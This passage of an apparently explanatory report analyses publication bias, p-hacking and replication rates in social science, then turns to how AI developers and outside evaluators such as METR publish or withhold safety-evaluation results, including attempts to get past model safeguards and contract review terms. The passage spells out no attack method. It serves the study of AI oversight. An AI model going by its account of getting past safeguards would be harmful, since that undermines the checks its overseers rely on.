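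This breaks the proofs' assumption that the chance of publication depends only on the statistical result. Of two studies with the same p-value, the one more likely to be published is now also more likely to be wrong.

There is some evidence that researchers favour surprising results. Berinsky and colleagues asked political scientists how likely they would be to submit, recommend or publish various hypothetical papers. Their supplement, *Supporting Information for: Publication Biases in Replication Studies* (2020), reports that an extremely surprising result raised that chance by 13.4 percentage points compared with an unsurprising one, and a somewhat surprising result by 10. A preference of this size would lower the replication rate only slightly. If plausible significant results had a 60% chance of publication and surprising ones 73%, the rate in the example would fall only to 64%. A few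 journals with a much stronger preference for surprising results could have a much lower replication rate than their field as a whole.

### How researchers respond to publication rules

All of these calculations assume that what journals accept doesn't affect how researchers behave. Vu concedes that this may be wrong. If journals reject null results, researchers may choose different questions, search through analyses for a significant result or push a nearly significant estimate over the threshold. Any of these changes the set of significant results, so journals' willingness to publish null results could indirectly affect the replication rate.

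If the fear of rejection led everyone in the example to make up to five attempts, the replication rate would fall to 49%. The rate might then recover if journals began to accept null results, because researchers would have less reason to keep trying. But selection could also raise the rate, because a researcher who can't publish a null result has a reason to avoid unlikely hypotheses and run larger studies. If this raised the base rate from 20% to 50% and nobody p-hacked, the replication rate would rise to 82%. Vu names ways researchers might respond but doesn't estimate the size of those responses.

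Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, do model researchers who respond to publication rules. The researchers in the model know that significant results are easier to publish, and they weigh the reward of publication against the drawbacks of p-hacking. They can p-hack in two ways, which Simonsohn distinguished. Fast p-hacking means obtaining a new estimate, for example by discarding a failed experiment and running it again. Slow p-hacking means making small changes to the analysis, such as moving the cut-off for outliers, until the result just reaches significance.

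The paper is about the bias of published estimates, not whether they replicate. When journals favour significant results regardless of sign, fast p-hacking always makes the bias worse. Slow p-hacking makes it worse if that preference is weak but can partly offset it if the preference is strong. Cai and colleagues applied a version of their model to two sets of studies and found that p-hacking may have reduced the bias from selective publication by as much as 54% in research on behavioural nudges (small changes in how people are offered a choice) but increased it by 27% in research on development aid and growth. They call this evidence suggestive, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how true effects are distributed.

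P-hacking can reduce the average bias of published results and still lower the replication rate. Suppose that journals in the 1,000-hypothesis example publish only significant results, and that every researcher whose estimate falls short of significance by up to half a standard error adjusts the analysis until it just passes. This adds 38 true positives and 75 false ones. The average bias falls from 0.57 to 0.31 standard errors, because the adjusted estimates sit at the threshold and are less inflated than the lucky ones already published. But the replication rate falls from 66% to 51%, because most of the added results are false. Cai and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out the effect of p-hacking on the number of false positives, so their finding is no reason to expect p-hacked results to replicate.

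### Selective publication of the replications

A large replication project reports every repeat, but a team that repeats a single study has to get its paper published. According to Druckman and colleagues, a failed replication is harder to publish because it is a null result, but more interesting because it contradicts an earlier study. They call the preference for replications that contradict earlier work "gotcha bias".

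Let R be the replication rate with every repeat published, q_s the chance that a successful repeat gets published and q_f the chance that a failed one does. The formula in the supplement then simplifies to

published replication rate = R·q_s ÷ [ R·q_s + (1 − R)·q_f ].

If the two chances are equal, they cancel and the published rate is R. A general reluctance to publish replications therefore does not change the published rate, as long as it reduces both chances in the same proportion.

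In the same survey, Druckman and colleagues got full or partial answers from 993 political scientists at American universities. Respondents gave a significant replication of a significant finding a 61.2% chance of moving towards publication, and a failed replication 49.1%. A null result that confirmed an earlier null result got only 39.1%. This difference shows gotcha bias, since contradicting a published finding raised a null result's chance by ten percentage points, though it stayed below that of a successful replication. With these figures, the published rate in the example would be 70% instead of 66%.

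Researchers were answering questions about imaginary papers and may have described themselves as fairer than they are. The gotcha bias also varied with sample size. According to the supplement, contradicting an earlier finding added about five points for a null replication with 50 participants and 15 points for one with 5,000, possibly because a null result from a large study is more convincing. In a field where debunking had become popular, failed replications might be easier to publish than successful ones. If they were twice as easy, the published rate in the example would fall to 49%.

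Even where these biases raise the published replication rate, they make the literature less accurate. Druckman and colleagues estimate that when no effect exists, 7.8% of published replications would report one, compared with 5% if every replication were published.

Researchers who replicate their own findings can inflate the rate further. Ulrich and Miller point out that five experiments with 36% power each would all succeed only 0.6% of the time. A paper that reports five successes out of five probably leaves out some failures or owes some of its successes to p-hacking. The result appears to have been replicated four times, but an independent team might well fail to replicate it in a single attempt.

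The table sets out the direction of each effect, using the standard definition of the replication rate except where it says otherwise.

| Kind of selection | Effect on the replication rate |
|---|---|
| Withholding null results, each study on its own result | None |
| Retrying a question and reporting only the first success | Lowers it |
| Withholding null results, if a repeated null counts as a success | Lowers or raises it |
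| Favouring very small p-values | Raises it |
| Favouring surprising significant results | Lowers it if surprising hypotheses are less often true |
| Researchers adapting to a preference for significant results | Lowers it if they p-hack, raises it if they choose safer hypotheses or larger samples |
| Publishing successful replications more readily than failed ones | Raises the published rate |
| Publishing failed replications more readily than successful ones | Lowers the published rate |

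## What large replication projects found

Most of the evidence on actual replication rates comes from four large projects. In each, researchers selected published findings by set rules, repeated the studies behind them with new data, and reported every replication they completed.

| Project | Positive results repeated | Effect the samples could detect | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 | The original effect, with 92% power on average | 36% |
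| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 | The original effect, with 92% power on average | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 75% of the original effect, then 50%, with 90% power | 62% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 274, from 164 papers | The original effect, with a median power of 99.6% | 49% of papers, 55% of results |

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Its 270 members usually took the last experiment in an article and chose one key result from it. They used the original materials and asked the original authors to comment on their plans. If the 97 positive results had all been true and accurately estimated, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect, measured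 as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology. Results with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the 32 with a p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated all 18 laboratory experiments with one common design that two top economics journals published from 2011 to 2014. Eleven replicated, and the effects averaged 66% of their original size. With only 18 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the replication rate runs from about 36% to 83%. The team thought it was too early to draw strong conclusions about differences between economics and psychology.

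Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, allowed for the possibility that the original estimates were too large. They first collected enough data to detect an effect three-quarters of the original size. If the result was null, they added data until they could detect an effect half the original size. On average, their samples were about five times as large as the originals. The replication rate was 57% after the first stage and 62% after the second. They estimated that the true positives had effects averaging 71% of the reported size, and concluded that both false positives and inflated estimates had contributed to the failures.

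The largest of the four projects, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), drew on 54 journals in six disciplines. It tested several results from some papers, so the replication rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once and 55.1% if each result does. Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but some disciplines had few papers and the differences could easily be due to chance. In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If there were no real effect, this would happen only 2.5% of the time, so some of the original studies probably had the direction wrong or measured something different from the replication.

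All these figures depend on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling each original study with its repeat and checking whether the combined result was significant, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from checking whether the repeat's confidence interval contained the original estimate. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a 2021 cancer biology project in which 40% of 97 positive effects replicated, compared with 80% of 15 null effects. Counting both together would have raised the project's rate to about 45%.

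### The usual rule for choosing a sample size

Replicators usually choose their sample size by assuming that the true effect is as large as the original estimate. If that estimate was z standard errors from zero and they want 90% power, they need (3.24/z)² times the original sample. The 3.24 is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 1.28, which leaves a 10% chance of missing significance if the assumption is right. Replicating a result that only just reached significance therefore takes 2.7 times the original sample, and replicating one that was five standard errors from zero takes less than half.

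The original estimate is never exactly right. The table shows the power replicators actually get when they aim for 90%.

| Original estimate compared with the true effect | Actual power of the repeat |
|---|---|
| Half as large | Almost 100% |
| Three-quarters as large | 99% |
| Equal | 90% |
| 1.25 times as large | 74% |
| 1.5 times as large | 58% |
| Twice as large | 37% |

Replicators who aim for 90% power based on the original effect estimates should expect to fall short of 90% power on average, even when the original studies are unbiased. Underestimating an effect can raise a replication's power by at most ten percentage points, but overestimating it can lower power by more than 50.

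The shortfall grows when the original studies have low power. Vu calculates that replicators who aim for a 90% success rate will succeed only about half the time if the original studies had 33% power, even if nobody p-hacks and journals publish everything. At that power, the true effect is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 29% too large.

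Planning for a smaller effect, as the 2018 team did, gives the repeats more statistical power, and the expected rate can then be above or below the target. Even very large samples can be too small if effects shrink enough. In the 2026 project, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which is 40% as large. A repeat with 99.6% power to detect an effect of the original size has a little under 50% power if the true effect is only 40% of that size.

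### Predicting replication rates from the original studies

Vu tested how much of the gap between the 92% target and the observed rates comes from weak original studies and this sample-size rule. Using only the original studies, Vu estimated how large the true effects in each field were and how precisely researchers had measured them, correcting for unpublished null results. Vu then simulated many studies from these estimates, kept the significant ones and simulated replications of them using the replicators' rule.

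| | Target | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 92% | 60.1% | 61.1% |
| Psychology | 92% | 53.9% | 35.6% |

The observed psychology rate differs slightly from 36.1% because Vu used only the 73 studies whose statistics suited the model. After Vu corrected an error in the data for one study, the predicted rate for psychology was 54.5% and the observed rate was 34.8%. The later version also covers the first stage of the 2018 project, where the predicted rate was 54.3% and the observed rate was 57.1%.

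The match in economics is close, but the prediction has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so an observed rate of 40% or 80% would also have been compatible with the model. Vu acknowledges this and does not conclude that p-hacking is absent from economics. The social science prediction is just as imprecise.

The model is more precise in psychology, but it fails there: the observed replication rate is almost 20 points below the prediction, with a standard error of about five points. Weak studies and the sample-size rule account for about two-thirds of the gap between the target and the observed rate. The model also predicts that effects in the replications should average 64% of their original size, but they averaged 37%.

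### What could explain the rest of the psychology gap

Hiding null results cannot explain the rest if each study is published or withheld based on its own result. Vu's fitted model already assumes that a clearly null result is only about 1% as likely to be published as a significant one. If all of those null results were published, the predicted replication rate would still be 54%.

P-hacking could explain some of the failures to replicate, and researchers may have p-hacked more because null results are hard to publish. The effects themselves may also have changed, because the replications used different participants in a different place several years later. The kind of hypothesis may matter too. The Open Science Collaboration found that 47% of simple effects replicated, compared with 22% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Surprising results also replicated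 less often, as one would expect if surprising hypotheses are less often true.

*Time to adjust* (2020) points to selection within a study. A psychology paper may test many effects and emphasise the significant ones without adjusting for the number of tests. This can happen even if every study is published. Across six large psychology projects, 90 of 190 replications (47%) were significant, so the 36% in the best-known project may be somewhat low for the field.

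Vu's model could also be wrong because it assumes that a true effect's size is unrelated to the precision of the study that measures it. If psychologists use larger samples when they expect small effects, this assumption is false and the prediction could be too high or too low.

### Forecasts for individual results

Vu and Faridani used the same fitted models to estimate how likely a result with a given p-value is to replicate at the original sample size.

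| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

In all three fields, a result needs a p-value of about 0.0001 or lower to have an 80% chance of replicating. Between 10% and 33% of the original results had p-values that low.

To check the method, Vu and Faridani recalculated their forecasts for the sample sizes the replicators actually used and compared them with prediction markets, where researchers had traded contracts whose value depended on whether a study would replicate. Both kinds of forecast existed for 70 studies. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

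| Brier score | Economics | Psychology | Social science | Average of the three fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasts | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| Prediction markets | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.190 | 0.220 |

The statistical forecasts used only the original test statistics, yet they did about as well as the markets, where researchers could read the papers and judge whether the claims were plausible. The forecasts were better by 0.004 overall, but the markets did better in social science, and neither did much better than always forecasting 50% in psychology. The markets also tended to be too optimistic. In economics, for example, Camerer and colleagues report that traders expected 75% of the studies to replicate.

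Under the same models, a single failed replication reveals little. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if a replication the same size as the original study would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. In economics, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near null. That chance rises only to 21% after a failed replication of the same size and falls to 2% after a successful one.

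### Why p-hacked methods can have higher replicability

Vu and Faridani also applied a more flexible version of their method to 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles in top economics journals. Some articles reported randomised trials, and others used observational methods, which show more signs of p-hacking, such as an unusual number of results just past the significance threshold. These signs are clearest in instrumental-variable studies, which estimate an effect using an outside factor that changes who receives a treatment. They are weaker in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in affected and unaffected groups.

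Vu and Faridani estimate that a randomised trial result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating, compared with 43% to 50% for the observational methods. If p-hacking were the main influence on replicability, the observational methods should do worse than the trials.

They attribute the difference to sample size. Observational studies often use very large datasets, which make the standard error small. An effect of a given size is then more standard errors from zero, so a result at p = 0.05 is less likely to be a lucky estimate of a tiny effect. Across the seven sets of studies they examined, the chance of replication rose steadily with the logarithm of the median sample size. A literature with more p-hacking can therefore still have a higher expected replication rate, if its larger samples raise the rate more than the p-hacking lowers it.

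However, these estimates are for hypothetical repeats, in which Vu and Faridani imagine drawing a new sample from the same population and running the same analysis. Nobody collected new data for the 684 articles. If an instrumental-variable study relies on a false assumption about cause and effect, the repeat will have the same flaw and may well reproduce the wrong result.

The estimates also leave out much of the possible effect of p-hacking. Vu and Faridani argue that misreporting a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049 matters little, because results with those two p-values have almost the same chance of replicating. That is reasonable for small changes to a p-value, but it doesn't cover a researcher who runs five experiments and reports only the one that worked. A published p-value of 0.01 would then be weaker evidence than it appears. The comparison shows that sample size can matter more than p-hacking,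 but it doesn't show that p-hacking is harmless.

### Does selection explain the psychology results?

Hung and Fithian (2019) seem to disagree with Vu. In *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment*, they describe the psychology data as "largely consistent with publication bias due to selection of significant effects".

In one of their examples, every study in a field measures a real effect that is one standard error from zero, and only the significant results enter a replication project. If the replications use the same sample size as the original studies, only about 17% will succeed, even though fewer than 1% of the original claims have the wrong direction. A low replication rate therefore doesn't show that many of the original claims were false.

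Hung and Fithian then looked for problems that selection could not explain. They first estimated how many of 68 significant psychology results had the wrong direction or no real effect. If an effect is zero, a significant p-value is as likely to lie between 0.025 and 0.05 as below 0.025. Eleven of the 68 p-values were between 0.025 and 0.05. Doubling that gives an estimate of 22 false claims, or 32%, which is more likely to be too high than too low because some of the 11 were probably true. Among results with a p-value below 0.005, the estimated share of false claims was 7%.

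They also checked whether each original study and its repeat could have measured the same true effect. Without allowing for selection, 18 of 46 pairs looked inconsistent. When they allowed for the original having to be significant, seven pairs (15%) did. Chance alone should make about 5% look inconsistent, and would produce seven or more less than 1% of the time. Selection therefore explains most of the apparent inconsistencies, but not all.

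This is consistent with the proof that hiding null results leaves the replication rate unchanged. Hung and Fithian correct for original results having entered the data because they were significant. They point out that both journals and replicators selected for significance, since the replicators mostly chose a significant finding as the key result of each paper. If journals had published every null result and the replicators had still chosen only significant ones, the estimates would be inflated in the same way and the same correction would apply.

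The two analyses make different comparisons. Hung and Fithian compare significant results with all results. Vu looks only at significant results and compares a world in which null results are hidden with one in which they are published. People use "publication bias" for both the focus on significant results and the hiding of null ones, which makes the two conclusions sound incompatible.

The two analyses differ on how much remains unexplained. Vu's model leaves a clear gap in psychology, whereas Hung and Fithian find no strong evidence that replicators widely failed to recreate the original experiments. They differ mainly because Hung and Fithian assume nothing about how large true effects tend to be. A tiny true effect can then explain almost any failed repeat of a barely significant result, so their test misses many real differences. Vu's test is more sensitive because it estimates the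 range of true effects from the original studies, but it depends on having the right model. Both analyses find more disagreement between the original studies and the repeats than selection on significance can explain.

### The missing comparison

None of the four projects can show what its replication rate would have been if journals had published every null result. Each calculated its rate from positive results, and none compared those results with studies from a field without selective publication.

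Very different explanations can fit the same replication rate. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) calculates a rate of 36% to 38% for psychology by assuming that 10% of tested hypotheses are true and that replications have 75% power, which would require the original studies to have about 35% to 40% power. The calculation does not need hidden null results or p-hacking, but the paper describes the match with the observed 36% as consistency rather than independent confirmation. A higher share of true hypotheses combined with p-hacking could produce the same rate.

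Economics had a higher replication rate than psychology in the first two projects, but this is no evidence that economists leave fewer null results unpublished. The fields also differ in their experiments, the strength of their original results and probably the size of their effects.

To measure the effect of selective publication, researchers would need to find two groups of studies that differ only in whether null results get published, then replicate the significant results from both with equal statistical power. If Vu is right and researchers behave the same way in both groups, the two replication rates should match. If researchers p-hack less when they can publish null results, the replication rate should be higher in the group where null results get published.

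## How many results go unpublished, and what registration changes

The large replication projects started from published results, so they could not measure how many null results go unpublished. Other researchers have tried to count these, with widely differing results, but most found that null results are much less likely to be published than significant ones.

### Following studies from the start

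The most direct way to measure how many results go unpublished is to take a complete list of studies and find out what happened to each one. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, provides such a list. Researchers propose survey experiments, reviewers choose the best proposals, and TESS pays for a representative sample of American adults. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 of the 249 experiments that TESS ran from 2002 to 2012, by searching for papers online and emailing researchers about more than 100 experiments for which the search had found nothing.

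About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Most of this gap arose before submission. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the experiments they did write up, publication was not significantly related to the strength of the result.

Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought their result had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Those two cases look like selection among attempts, which can lower the replication rate, while the other 24 are closer to the selection between studies in Vu's proof, which does not lower it.

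*Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) surveyed people who applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. The table compares the experiments TESS funded in the two periods.

| | Strong results, 2002–2012 | Null results, 2002–2012 | Significant results, 2012–2018 | Null results, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | about 5% | 65% | 8% | 28% |
| Published | about 60% | 20% | 75% | 46% |

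The file drawer had shrunk a lot, mainly because more researchers wrote up their null results. The published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025), notes that the later period coincided with the open science movement, but the data cannot show what caused the change. The two columns for null results are not quite comparable, because the later survey had no "mixed" category and relied entirely on researchers' own accounts.

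In the later period, journals accepted 82% of the significant results and 81% of the null results that TESS researchers submitted. These similar rates suggest that some researchers give up on null results that a journal would have accepted. They don't prove that editors are indifferent to significance, since researchers may submit only their most convincing null results.

Few fields have a complete list like this one. TESS experiments also pass peer review before they begin and have adequate samples, so a null result from TESS is more informative than most. Franco and colleagues think selection is probably at least as strong elsewhere in social science.

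### Counting null results in print

Published papers are easier to find, and researchers can count them across a whole discipline. Briggs and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify the abstracts of their political science articles, after checking that it missed fewer details than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and only 1.7% reported only null results. The share with only null results was 1.8% in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024, so the improvement at TESS does not show up in the discipline as a whole.

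We can't tell from published papers how many null results researchers obtained, so Briggs and colleagues had to assume a number. They suppose that 75% of hypotheses are true, that power is 25% and that each study runs five independent tests. Each test then has an 80% chance of a null result, and all five come out null in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of studies. If a third of studies find nothing but fewer than 2% of abstracts report only null results, most of those studies must have gone unpublished or been reported differently. If every study with a significant result gets published, the model implies that a study without one has about a 4% chance of appearing with a null result in its abstract. The ratio between the two chances is about 26 to one, compared with three to one in the earlier TESS data.

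The ratio is larger partly because it covers more kinds of selection. A researcher who p-hacks a null result until it is significant makes null-only abstracts rarer, even though the study gets published. Briggs and colleagues say they cannot separate these mechanisms.

Their ratio also depends heavily on the number of tests. If each study ran ten independent tests and each had a 70% chance of a null result, fewer than 3% of studies would have only null results. The same formula then implies that about 63% of those studies get published. Authors would have omitted most of the missing null results from the abstracts of published papers. But tests within one paper usually overlap, so studies with no significant results are more common than this calculation suggests.

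These estimates can be applied to the example of 1,000 hypotheses, with one study for each.

| | Significant results published | Null results published | False positives as a share of published studies | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything published | 100% | 100% | 4% | 66% |
| TESS, 2012–2018 | 75% | 46% | 6% | 66% |
| TESS, 2002–2012 | 60% | 20% | 9% | 66% |
| Political science, main assumptions | 100% | 4% | 23% | 66% |

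From the first row to the last, false positives become almost six times as common among published studies, while the replication rate stays the same.

### Asking researchers about imaginary papers

Studies with null results may differ in quality from other studies, so proving that the result itself affects publication takes an experiment, not just tracking studies or counting papers. Druckman and colleagues asked the political scientists in their survey to judge five imaginary papers as the author and five as a reviewer, and asked those who had edited a journal to judge another five as the editor. The result, sample size and other features varied at random across the papers, but the methods were always described as seemingly sound.

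For original studies, respondents gave a significant result a 67.1% chance of moving towards publication and a null result 45.2%. Because the features varied at random, the null result itself must account for the 22-percentage-point gap. If a paper had to pass an author, a reviewer and an editor, each with these chances, 30% of significant results would get through, compared with 9% of null results. The real gap may be smaller, since Moniz and colleagues found no penalty for null results once researchers had submitted them. We also can't tell from the survey how researchers treat results that narrowly miss significance, because the imaginary null results all had p-values above 0.75.

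### What a trial registry reveals

A registry is a public list on which researchers record a study and its hypotheses, ideally before they begin. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) extracted 5,048 hypotheses from 317 randomised trials added to the American Economic Association's registry from 2015 to 2017. Eight or nine years after registration, the average trial had public results for 42% of its hypotheses. Of the public results, 64% were null.

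That share is surprisingly high compared with the 1.7% in political science, but the two figures measure different things. The median trial had nine hypotheses, so a paper can report null results for most of them and still have a significant result to put in its abstract.

Sixty-one of the trials had no paper, and the other 256 had papers that covered, on average, 52% of their registered hypotheses. Trials without a paper therefore account for only about a third of the average share of hypotheses that went unreported. Authors left the rest out of their papers, so a search for unpublished studies would not find them.

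Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then ran an experiment on the researchers who ran the trials. A control group received nothing. A second group received an email encouraging them to report their results on a blank form, and a third received a form already filled in with their hypotheses and any results Hoces de la Guardia's team had found. A fourth group received the filled-in form and an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500.

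The blank form did not increase the share of results available. The completed form increased it by about six percentage points and produced explanations for another nine points. The offer of help added nothing further. The two gains together equal 28% of the missing share.

The prompts uncovered fewer hidden results than that figure suggests. Only about 2.5 of the six points came from results that were not already public. The rest were results the team had overlooked or had judged not to match the hypothesis. The nine points of explanations all concern hypotheses that had no result to hide, because the intervention failed or never took place, or because nobody collected the data.

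The missing results are not necessarily null, either. Of the results reported after the prompts, 68% were null, close to the share among results already public. This is weak evidence about the results still missing, because the new ones came from only 27 trials whose authors chose to respond.

A registry lets readers compare the number of published results with the number of studies registered. In the example, someone who sees only that 92 of 140 significant results replicated cannot tell whether researchers ran 200 studies or 1,000. A complete registry would list all 1,000, so readers could see which studies were unpublished, even without knowing what they had found. It would also show whether researchers had reported only some of their attempts, provided that they registered each one separately.

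Real registries are far from complete. Abrams, Libgober and List, in *Research Registries*, found that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics were not registered, and that only half of the registered trials had been entered before the intervention began. Late registration is a serious weakness because a researcher who already knows the results can choose which trials to list. A registry of AI safety evaluations would have the same problem.

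Researchers can fill some of the gaps from other records. In *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026) combined registries with funders' records and other sources to find trials of programmes that text or call parents about their children's schooling. They used the sample sizes of trials that nobody had written up to help estimate how often null results go unwritten. Researchers wrote up null results for test scores at high rates, so a large file drawer is not inevitable. Larger trials also seemed to have smaller true effects, whereas Vu's model assumes that effect size and precision are unrelated.

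### Does registration change what gets published?

In the political science data, 6.3% of preregistered articles reported only null results in the abstract, compared with 1.7% of all statistical articles. At least one null result appeared in 39% of preregistered abstracts and 18% of all abstracts. Briggs and colleagues warn that preregistration may not have caused these differences, because researchers who choose to preregister may already be more willing to report null results.

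A registered report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard articles had significant results, but 44% of registered reports did. Researchers may also use registered reports to test hypotheses they are less sure about, which could explain part of the gap.

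### Who is harmed by missing null results?

Some critics of preregistration argue that science needs better theories instead, because scientists with good theories could interpret a biased literature correctly without the missing studies. The philosophers Heesen and Bright (2025) respond in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* by assuming, for the sake of argument, a scientist who reasons perfectly and knows exactly which results journals publish.

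Suppose journals publish an estimate only if it is more than k from zero. The scientist can then correct for selection by dividing the usual likelihood of the estimate by the chance of a publishable result:

corrected likelihood of y, given a true effect μ = f(y | μ) ÷ Pr( |X| > k, given μ ).

Here f is the normal density and X is the estimate from any study, published or not. In Vu's drug simulation, the true effect is 2.5 but the significant estimates average 2.99. A naive reader who sees only those estimates will conclude that the effect is 2.99, however many studies they read. The informed scientist can work out that a true effect of 2.5 would produce that average.

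The correction can also reverse which hypothesis a single result supports. Without it, a published estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 favours a true effect of 2 over no effect by about seven to one. With it, the same estimate slightly favours no effect, by 1.4 to one, because researchers who kept testing a useless drug until they got a significant result would usually end up with an estimate close to 2. The correction is appropriate only if there may be hidden attempts at the same question. If each question gets exactly one study, a significant result needs no correction, which is why the publication probability cancels out of Vu and Faridani's formula.

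Heesen and Bright also prove that the informed scientist may sometimes prefer publication bias. Reading a study takes time, and a scientist who only needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative learns most from large estimates. If the significance threshold is high enough, one published result establishes the sign so firmly that reading more studies would not be worth the time. Heesen and Bright regard this case as somewhat contrived.

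Heesen and Bright's main reply to the critics is that science should benefit society, not just scientists. Society gets most of that benefit through what they call go-betweens, such as journalists, civil servants and consultants, who seldom know how journals select results. They simulated readers who need to estimate the size of an effect, not just its sign. Under publication bias, naive readers, who don't account for this selection, always did worse than informed ones, and they gained more when everything was published. In two of the four settings, publishing everything was best at every level of reading effort shown. In the other two, it was best for naive readers until the effort became fairly high.

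The argument is probably stronger in practice, since few scientists could make the correction either. They would need to know how strong selection is in their field, and estimates for social science range from less than two to one in the later TESS data to about 26 to one in political science.

Heesen and Bright conclude only that there is a case for measures such as mandatory preregistration, even if scientists would not find them worth the effort. The measures could also have drawbacks. For example, if journals agreed more readily to publish the plans of well-known researchers, junior researchers could find it harder to get grants or tenure.

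## What AI developers and outside evaluators publish and withhold

The informed scientist in Heesen and Bright's model can correct for missing results because they know which ones journals leave out. This correction is harder in AI safety because which results are most likely to go missing depends on who ran the test.

### Who gains from which result

*EvalSafetyGap* points out that academic researchers gain from reporting successful attacks and large effects, while developers may gain from reporting defences that held. Suppose a university team tries ten ways of getting past a model's safeguards and one works. The team will probably write its paper about that one. If the developer runs the same ten attacks, it can report that its safeguards stopped 90% of them. Both reports would be accurate, but they would leave readers with opposite impressions of the model.

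Developers can also gain from publishing evidence that their models are dangerous. A high score on a hacking test advertises the model's abilities, and a company that never reported bad news would lose credibility. Developers are probably most tempted to withhold a result when it would delay a release or show that a safeguard had failed. Nobody has measured how strong this temptation is, because there is no complete public list of AI evaluations like the one TESS keeps of its experiments.

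Outside evaluators have mixed incentives. A serious finding can build an evaluator's reputation, but evaluators need a company's permission to test a model before its release. The nonprofit METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how this affected what it published. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

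Payment is another possible influence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no money for its assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even when a fee doesn't depend on the results, an evaluator may hope for another contract, and the companies choose their own evaluators.

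### What companies could block or remove

In 2025, OpenAI could block an outside evaluator's report entirely. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Under these contracts, the organisations could publish their research only after submitting it "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says the reviews are meant to protect confidential information and check facts, but the contracts define confidential information very broadly, to include the outputs of any model that is not yet public on the proposed publication date, the work the evaluator produced for OpenAI, and the terms of the contract.

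These terms would have allowed OpenAI to block a report because of its conclusions, but there is no evidence that it did. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published reports on OpenAI models after such reviews, and the one edit that METR has described in detail was minor. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR's draft mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version, to show how the company had responded to a request for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same after OpenAI read the draft. The deleted passage contained no dangerous detail and apparently nothing that would help a competitor build a model, but deleting it did not hide a test result.

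The known edits were all to reports that were eventually published. If OpenAI had refused to approve a report, the contract might have prevented the evaluator from telling anyone.

Companies also choose which outside findings to include in their own documents. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes as testers of its models. It said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so when a card doesn't mention a tester's result, readers can't tell whether the tester found nothing, something minor or something unwelcome.

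Evaluators can avoid these restrictions by testing models that are already public. Nearly all the assessments that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026 were partnerships with the developer. The three exceptions covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release their models' weights. METR needed nobody's approval to publish those three, but it could test the models only after their release.

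### A pilot that companies could leave silently

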